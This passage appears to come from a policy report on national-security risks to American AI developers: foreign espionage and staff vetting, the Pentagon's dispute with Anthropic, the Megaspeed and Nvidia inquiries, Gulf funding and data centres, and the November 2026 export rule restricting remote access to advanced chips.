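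Abouammo was an American citizen and Alzabarah was Saudi, so a rule against foreign employees would have excluded only Alzabarah. Neither the Chinese nor the Saudi approach depended on a legal order. A paid trip or a generous gift gives the target a reason to keep talking, and he may not realise at first that he is dealing with a government.

No public case shows a state using these methods to obtain a frontier model. Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the closest case, but the judge found no indication that he meant to give the secrets to Chinese officials.

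### The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic's staff

The National Intelligence Law came up in an American court in March 2026, when Anthropic was suing over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The two had disagreed over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the designation in a sworn declaration.

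Michael's main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it disapproved of how the military was using the model. He also argued that the company employed many foreign nationals, including many from China, and that this increased the risk if those employees complied with China's National Intelligence Law. He acknowledged that other American developers might pose a similar risk, but said their security assurances and trustworthy conduct reduced it.

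Michael's argument is about the opportunity to help China, and he did not accuse any Anthropic employee of doing so. Nationality also matters less to his argument than it first appears, because he was willing to trust companies with similar workforces if he trusted their management.

Anthropic's head of public-sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in his own declaration. He said that the staff who worked on its models for classified use had passed the government's clearance process, and that he knew of no other AI company where cleared staff had built such models. He added that Anthropic could not access or switch off a model once a contractor had installed it on an isolated government network. The clearances address the concern about people working on the classified models, but not about employees without clearances who helped train the original Claude.

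The defence procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) defines "supply-chain risk" more narrowly than ordinary usage does, as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a covered system in order to spy on it or degrade it. An employee acting for China could fit that definition if he planted a hidden behaviour in Claude. Describing Anthropic's training methods to an official in Beijing would be a security problem, but not obviously sabotage of a Pentagon system. A second statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713) refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and also covers the extraction of data.

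The first court rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation under the first statute, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under the second statute while it considered the company's challenge. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither established that Anthropic's foreign staff had put a military system at risk.

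### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The inquiries of November 2026 concern Megaspeed, a supplier rather than a developer. The Singapore company rents out computing power and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Its assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to AP. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries and remains its largest customer.

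Investigators want to know whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. A second question is whether its former chief executive, Alice Huang, worked for Chinese intelligence and gained any influence over Nvidia through its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The two Huangs are not related, but they had a personal relationship that he did not report to Nvidia's board or the government. Evidence of smuggling would not prove espionage, and she could have passed on information even if Megaspeed smuggled no chips.

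According to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. Justice then took over the criminal investigation. The statement mentions 17 defendants charged in six other semiconductor cases, but no charge against Megaspeed.

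The New York Times claimed that Commerce stopped its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. The joint statement promises to correct inaccurate reporting but doesn't address this claim directly. Commerce could have halted its own work while Justice continued the case.

Singapore's police investigated whether companies had made false declarations about where servers were going. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know if they had gone on to another destination. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that police did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence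 over the declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at the company. They gave her a stern warning for this and barred her from returning to Singapore.

Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The ministry complains that Supermicro, an American server supplier, gave limited cooperation and that Washington provided little help with the company despite repeated requests. Singapore also does not enforce other countries' export controls, so a company could break American rules without breaking Singapore's.

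#### What the chip figures show

The largest smuggling claim is that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Neither the joint statement nor Singapore's statement confirms that figure. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that the company imported $787 million of chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Tom's Hardware describes a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months, either through other sellers or directly from Nvidia. Nvidia replied that Commerce had given it permission to ship. If so, the "no sell" list did not completely cut Megaspeed off. However, imports into Southeast Asia do not prove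 that chips reached China.

The best physical evidence is in Shanghai, where filings reviewed by Bloomberg place a Blackwell rack with 72 of Nvidia's advanced chips, and a second Blackwell server, in a data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Two Chinese firms had used the equipment to obtain financing. Shipping these chips to China without an American licence was illegal, so the filings are strong evidence that someone diverted them. The filings do not show who sent the rack there, and the equipment is a tiny part of the alleged $2 billion.

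Nvidia said in December 2025 that its review had found no diversion by Megaspeed. But Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect its shipments, and that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the list for that reason. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". His testimony makes Nvidia's finding less reassuring, because a review could easily miss diverted chips if it could not examine all the boxes.

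#### What the espionage allegations show

The Times reported that American intelligence agencies had determined that Alice Huang was feeding information to Beijing, but the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said in mid-November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, according to Sharma, in *Singapore says Alice Huang’s passport seized in 2025*. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security, and that the evidence so far suggested she was probably an "asset", someone who shared information, rather than a trained spy. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) adds that Reuters could not verify the espionage claims, which Beijing denies.

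Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November after President Trump pressed for his reinstatement. The next day, Todd Blanche said that several departments and intelligence agencies had concluded Huang posed no national security risk, according to The News International's *Todd Blanche says DOJ has cleared Nvdia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). But The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that the Justice Department had not formally investigated him and that no agency had opened a counterintelligence inquiry into him.

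Blanche had relied on the investigations of Megaspeed and Supermicro, in which Nvidia cooperated and was not a target. Those investigations had produced no evidence that Jensen Huang acted for China or knowingly transferred sensitive technology, but they were continuing and that could change. The lack of evidence counts in his favour, but less than it would if his own conduct had been investigated.

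Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information and had not believed she was a spy (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said the government had never briefed him about her. The FBI had given Nvidia's leadership at least two briefings on Chinese espionage methods, but it is unclear whether he attended or whether they covered her.

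Jensen Huang was vaguer about Megaspeed. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he said he had learned of government investigations into the company in 2024 but could not recall when he found out about the "no sell" listing. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang insisted his statements were truthful.

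Teter also testified that Alice Huang asked for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, and did not get it. This is the most specific sign so far that she sought influence at the company, although ordinary ambition could also explain the request. Jensen Huang's lobbying for sales to China is also weak evidence of foreign influence, because Nvidia stood to make billions from those sales.

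The record does establish a serious failure of ordinary corporate controls. The head of a sensitive supplier had an undisclosed relationship with the head of a large customer while his company was deciding whether it could trust her. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security and export controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee also wants to examine the government's part, and has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December.

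Beijing's best-documented pressure on Nvidia has been public. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Beijing later kept most of the licensed H200 chips out of the mainland. A government that controls access to a valuable market could also demand source code or design details in exchange for entry. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has made such an exchange.

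### Gulf money in American developers

American developers have raised money from Gulf state funds to cover training costs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, invested in OpenAI in 2024 and helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic, and both funds have backed xAI. The developers have not published the size of most of these holdings.

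Shares can come with a board seat, regular financial reports, a vote on a sale of the company or the right to buy into the next funding round, but a passive investor may get little beyond a claim on future profits. None of these rights would normally let an investor see model weights, though a director could ask for briefings that an ordinary shareholder would not receive.

Investors can also gain influence that no contract gives them. Suppose a fund owns 2 per cent of a developer and has no board seat, but the developer expects it to provide $5 billion of a $20 billion round next year. Managers might hesitate to refuse the fund's home government a data centre or early access to a model. In a message to Anthropic's staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei said he wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf, but warned that the implicit promise of future money could give investors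 soft power and make their later requests harder to resist.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review even a small stake in certain sensitive businesses if the investor gains a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the sensitive technology. The committee can require the investor to give up those rights, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

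This gives a fund a good reason to accept a passive stake, which limits formal access well. It does not address the soft power that worried Amodei, because the committee reviews transactions and that influence comes from a transaction that has not happened yet. The definition of a sensitive business also depends partly on the export control lists. Because BIS rescinded its control on model weights, holding them does not by itself make a developer a sensitive business, though its other technology or its customers' personal data might.

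Most publicly documented influence between the United States and the Emirates over AI has been American influence on the Emirates. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, over alleged links to Chinese military suppliers. G42 denied the links but agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security assurances that both governments supported. The covert Emirati influence operation that Anthropic found in 2026 used ordinary Claude accounts, and Anthropic did not attribute it to any investor's privileges.

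### Data centres on a foreign government's territory

The Gulf states also offer land, cheap energy and quick permits. OpenAI and Oracle agreed in May 2025 to operate a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, has agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI.

A host government, unlike a shareholder, can send police into the building, cut off the power, seize equipment or arrest local managers. It can also pass a law requiring the operator to hand over data. Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the authorities account information about the journalist Shi Tao, whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. In that case, a host state compelled an American technology company to cooperate, although it obtained a customer's identity and not the company's technology.

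In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42 and is the Emirates' national security adviser. An American developer might therefore negotiate with him over its funding, its data centre and a security request. This could give him several ways to put pressure on the developer, but there is no public evidence that he has used them to obtain model weights or restricted research.

Contract terms can reduce the risk by letting the American operator control the software, choose who enters the server rooms and keep the encryption keys outside the country. If police entered without permission, the operator could withhold the keys to prevent the servers from restarting. This would protect weights in storage much better than a model already running. The developer could reduce the potential loss further by keeping its best undisclosed models in the United States.

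A host government that seized a data centre would keep the chips but probably lose the seller's support and future deliveries, a serious loss if it planned to build an AI industry. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The new licensing rule on remote access to chips gives Washington another opportunity to set terms.

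These arrangements offer little protection against a third country. Amazon reported in March 2026 that drone strikes during the war with Iran had hit two of its data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The attackers gained no control over Amazon or its technology, but the strikes showed that a hostile neighbour could interrupt American computing services without the host's consent.

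### Vetting without losing foreign researchers

A simple ban on foreign staff would deprive American developers of many of their best people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 proposal, quotes this figure and one from MacroPolo's talent tracker. In the tracker, researchers with a Chinese undergraduate degree made up 38 per cent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

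These figures don't measure how many employees a ban would affect, because someone born in Shanghai may be an American citizen and an American who studied in London counts as foreign-educated. Companies don't publish the nationalities of their researchers, so AFPI's claim that perhaps half are unvetted Chinese nationals is hard to check. The conference figures do suggest that a developer that stopped hiring Chinese graduates would exclude a large share of the field's researchers.

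Just Security proposes to match the checks to the harm that a person's access could cause:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
- Those who query unreleased models, or test models for hacking or weapons abilities, would face a closer review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuing checks, on criteria adapted from government security clearances.

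The closer review would ask about regular travel, continuing contact with a foreign government's agents, and business or financial ties abroad. Nationality alone would not decide the result. The Twitter case supports this approach more than a ban, since questions about unexplained payments might have exposed Abouammo.

It makes sense to check fewer people more carefully, because a broad review can put many innocent people under suspicion. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees with close family in a rival state, and that state is putting pressure on two of them. A review that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will put about 50 innocent people under suspicion to find at most two. If only 40 of the 1,000 can move the weights, reviewing just those 40 would wrongly flag about two. These numbers are invented, but any developer that screened a large workforce for something rare would face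 the same problem.

California law complicates these checks. When an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a worker, it generally has to explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the worker request the report. That protects employees from secret accusations, but it could also warn someone who was working for a foreign intelligence service. Just Security suggests that federal agencies, as part of the vetting help promised in the June presidential memorandum, keep the sensitive intelligence and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state procedures for a small set of roles.

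An employee would find it hard to challenge a recommendation given without reasons, particularly if it rested on a relative he had not seen for years. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics said it treated people with ties to China as suspects. A workable scheme would need some independent appeal, even if the person hearing it could see evidence that the employee could not.

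Some foreign staff would still need an export licence for controlled work, and the existing exceptions for partner countries do not cover Chinese nationals. An employer has to apply separately for each person and keep that person away from the controlled material while the application is pending. For defence technology under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore proposes keeping Chinese nationals out of tests designed to produce weapons information, while letting them work on frontier models more generally.

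Vetting also cannot predict whom a foreign government will threaten next year. An engineer may have nothing to report when he joins and later learn that police have visited his parents. He is more likely to tell his employer if he expects help and a temporary change of duties than if he expects to lose his job. Requiring two people to approve moving the weights would protect the company in the meantime.

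According to The Information, administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models before the June order against Anthropic briefly did so at that company. Beijing already recruits researchers through state talent programmes. If a ban drove foreign employees out and they joined Chinese developers, they would take with them much of the expertise it was meant to protect.

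## Controls on chips and rented computing power

Chips are easier to control than researchers or model files. An engineer can take knowledge of a training method abroad, and a thief can copy model weights, but training a large model requires thousands of expensive machines, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* cites Jensen Huang's remark that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a backpack.

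The chips also come from very few companies, and American law covers nearly all of them. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to exports from the United States would miss many sales. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* explains that the October 2022 rules dealt with this through the "foreign direct product rule", which applies American export law to chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. Every chip factory uses some American equipment, so the United States could claim control over every advanced AI chip in the world.

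### Renting what a company cannot buy

These rules controlled where chips were sent, so they did not cover renting chips that stayed abroad. A developer in Beijing that could not buy Nvidia's H100 chips could pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on them, send its code and training data over the internet, and download the trained model's weights. BIS had said for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing power was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the Commerce Department considered regulating cloud computing in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority.

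CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. By January 2025 the trade was much larger. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly equal to Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

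### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration sought to control chip sales almost everywhere. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies were in the top tier, while many other countries would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import. A customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Developers could also have needed a licence to send the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad.

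BIS announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq, the guidance BIS issued instead warned that training a model for a Chinese company in a foreign data centre was a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, and that a foreign company doing this work could be added to the Entity List. The guidance discouraged some rentals but did not ban them generally, and companies kept building data centres in Southeast Asia for another 18 months.

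The formal rescission in November 2026 removed the country tiers and the control on model weights. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it can still regulate a Taiwanese-made chip shipped between two foreign countries.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it before BIS has considered public comments. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual advance notice. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could then revise the rule.

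A server maker that wants to sell H100s to a data-centre operator in Japan needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. A ByteDance subsidiary in Tokyo therefore counts. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' ratings, and according to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all the covered companies receive at a data centre. If the operator rents 500 H100s to ByteDance and 400 to Alibaba, neither customer exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do.

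The operator can't avoid the threshold by moving Alibaba to a second building that is part of the same system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the links are only digital. Alibaba could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work much better for answering users' questions, since each question can go to a different site. The rule therefore probably restricts training more than everyday use.

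The rule uses the EAR's broad definition of "knowledge", as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. The server maker has to ask how the data centre's operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless the maker resolves the doubt before the sale.

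The checks also have to extend beyond the companies that sign rental contracts. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A Japanese start-up renting 1,000 H100s, for example, would have to tell the operator whom it was working for.

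The duty continues after the sale. If the operator takes on its first large Chinese customers a year later, the rule treats the change as a new transfer and requires a licence, no matter who imported the chips. The server maker has to warn the buyer about this in writing.

BIS will consider applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply. Most direct chip sales to Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial, so BIS might let a company rent a chip that it would not let the company buy.

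The main exemption is for computing power used only in a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. Katten notes that the rule's introduction states that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days, although the rule itself exempts them.

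#### Existing rentals

An operator that already provides this much computing power to covered companies has 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The threat of future restrictions gives an operator planning to buy Nvidia's next chips a strong reason to comply, but an operator that already has all the chips it needs might continue without a licence.

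BIS also maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips that were "for" a Chinese company. In May 2026 guidance, BIS confirmed that this included chips for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). It now says the requirement also applies when a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS says companies that broke this rule "should" report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice about renting.

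Nvidia had told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* in Tom's Hardware. That limit is consistent with BIS's reading of the 2023 rule but not with the new threshold. Under Nvidia's limit, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 to Chinese companies, which is more than five times the new threshold.

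The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. ByteDance could therefore rent 4,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it. National Law Review bases this reading on the rule's reference to "foreign" data centres.

### What the threshold allows

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives about 758 chips. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware:

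| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold of 758 H100s is far smaller than a frontier training cluster. xAI said its Colossus cluster had 100,000 H100s when it opened in 2024, about 130 times the threshold, and the largest clusters have grown since then. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 758 of them use about one megawatt. The cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi is meant to use a thousand times as much.

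A developer could still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. The full training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days if every chip ran continuously. The same training would take about five months on 757 chips. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent enough computing power at a single site to repeat DeepSeek's 2024 work, but it would need far more to match a frontier developer in 2026.

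### The five added countries

The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert chips to China. Exports to many Middle Eastern countries, including the Emirates, already needed licences. Fedasiuk says the four Southeast Asian countries have been hubs for transshipment or rentals. He finds Brazil harder to explain, but points to its growing computing industry and weaker rules on disclosing who owns a company.

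BIS will judge applications partly by how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. It can add more countries. It also says it might use import restrictions and Entity List designations to respond to countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

This part of the rule requires no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files a monthly report. Microsoft could therefore add chips in Singapore without a licence, while the local telecoms company Singtel would need one. Microsoft would still need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP there, because the worldwide control also applies to American operators.

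Another part of the rule covers Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and have them made abroad. It limits how chip factories can show that such a chip is too weak to need a licence. Without this limit, a company that lost access to rented Nvidia chips could try to order a substitute from a foreign factory.

### Evidence of smuggling and renting

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people associated with the server supplier Supermicro over an alleged smuggling scheme. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that charges that month involved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips bound for China. In a November 2025 case, the accused allegedly sent chips through Thailand and Malaysia.

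Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators find, so they can't give a total. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If that is right, and a chip costs $30,000, those networks alone handled more than 26,000 chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These estimates are good evidence that the trade was large, but their wide range makes it hard to judge how much it helped any one developer.

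Even 140,000 smuggled chips would not necessarily form a frontier cluster, because smugglers deliver to many buyers and a developer needs its chips together on one fast network to train a large model efficiently. The US government also approved far more chips than that for Chinese companies, nearly 900,000 from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee licensing data reported by Head Topics. However, the Chinese government kept most of the H200s out of the country.

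Trade figures are a poor guide to smuggling. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. Fedasiuk treats a similar figure as a sign of how much computing power Chinese developers might be renting in the region. But chips going to an American company could also be recorded as a sale to Singapore, so the figure does not show who used them.

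The evidence that Chinese developers rent advanced chips is more specific. Fedasiuk says the White House stated that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. Nvidia's GB300 chips are much more advanced than any Washington has licensed for China. He also cites research by a former OpenAI employee, which found that developers trained nearly every frontier Chinese model on frontier hardware. This evidence supports restricting rentals. It also weakens the argument that good Chinese models show chip controls can't work, since the developers had access to advanced chips.

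### Whether Chinese developers are short of chips

Some of the most useful evidence on chip controls comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek attributed gaps in its V3.2 model's general knowledge to training it with less computing power than was used for the leading closed models. The paper's explanation is more convincing than Liang's because it is technical and fits what developers know about training, whereas an executive might blame American policy for a disappointing product.

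V3 also shows how slowly the controls can work. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to stay within the 2022 limits, and BIS did not bar it until October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on these chips, which had been legal to sell to China for about a year. DeepSeek owed much of its progress to efficient engineering, and some of it to BIS having set the limit in the wrong place.

Paul Triolo of Albright Stonebridge, an American consultancy, says Chinese companies get by with a mix of older Nvidia chips and domestic ones, but this mix is not enough for companies competing at the frontier. In Pak (2026), *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, he says Chinese developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia's chips. He adds that Chinese chipmakers haven't kept up with demand, but thinks supply could begin to improve in 2027. Haishi Li of Hong Kong University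 expects the new rule to raise costs and slow Chinese AI companies, but calls it "great news" for Chinese chipmakers.

On this evidence, the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. How much they have slowed model development is less clear, because developers made up for some of the shortage by renting computing power and stockpiling chips.

### Two bills in Congress

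The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would give BIS clearer authority over rented computing power. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or cloud services, to items that the EAR already cover. The Senate version, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties but had not passed the Senate by early December. The legislation will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

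The bill still matters even though BIS has issued its rule. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, and BIS's earlier support for the bill would help a company challenge the rule. The bill could also deal with the gap for American data centres. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, it aims to clarify that certain foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States falls under export controls.

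To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would make Commerce require a way of verifying where advanced chips are, and would make chip companies report credible information about diversion. One way to verify a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a trusted server and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Shanghai. Timing the reply doesn't show who is renting the chip, which is why supporters of tighter controls want both bills.

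The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and the Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites people who said that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version. Neither chamber had yet passed that version, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions to that act on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres. The defence bill might therefore cover some rented computing power even if the Remote Access Security Act lapses.

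### Whether the rule is worth its costs

The best argument for the rule is that chip controls made little sense without it. Washington barred Moonshot from buying a GB300 because of what the company might do with it, and Moonshot could do the same things with a rented one. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes a statement by John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. The licence requirement also gives Washington a record of who is renting the chips, which it largely lacked.

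A rental contract is easier to end than a sale is to reverse, and an operator may be able to see how much computing power a customer uses. The rule's effect would depend partly on how many applications BIS approved. If BIS rejected nearly all of them, Chinese developers would have more reason to buy smuggled chips, which no American company can monitor. If it approved most of them, the developers would keep much of the computing power the rule is supposed to deny them.

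#### Enforcement

Fedasiuk supports the rule but says it is "all going to come down to enforcement". BIS can't inspect every data centre, so it relies on sellers to question operators and operators to question customers. A Chinese company could rent computing power through a Japanese shell company with a local director, and the operator might honestly report that it had no Chinese customers. Megaspeed obstructed some of Nvidia's inspections even though Nvidia supplied its chips.

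Still, a rented cluster is easier to investigate than a smuggled one in China, because the building is in a country that may cooperate. Wong says Singapore tracks how companies deploy chips in its data centres and can help American officials check them. Malaysia's trade minister says data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Comparing the two figures could reveal undeclared chips. For example, an operator that reported 500 H100s but used ten megawatts would be using far more electricity than those chips need.

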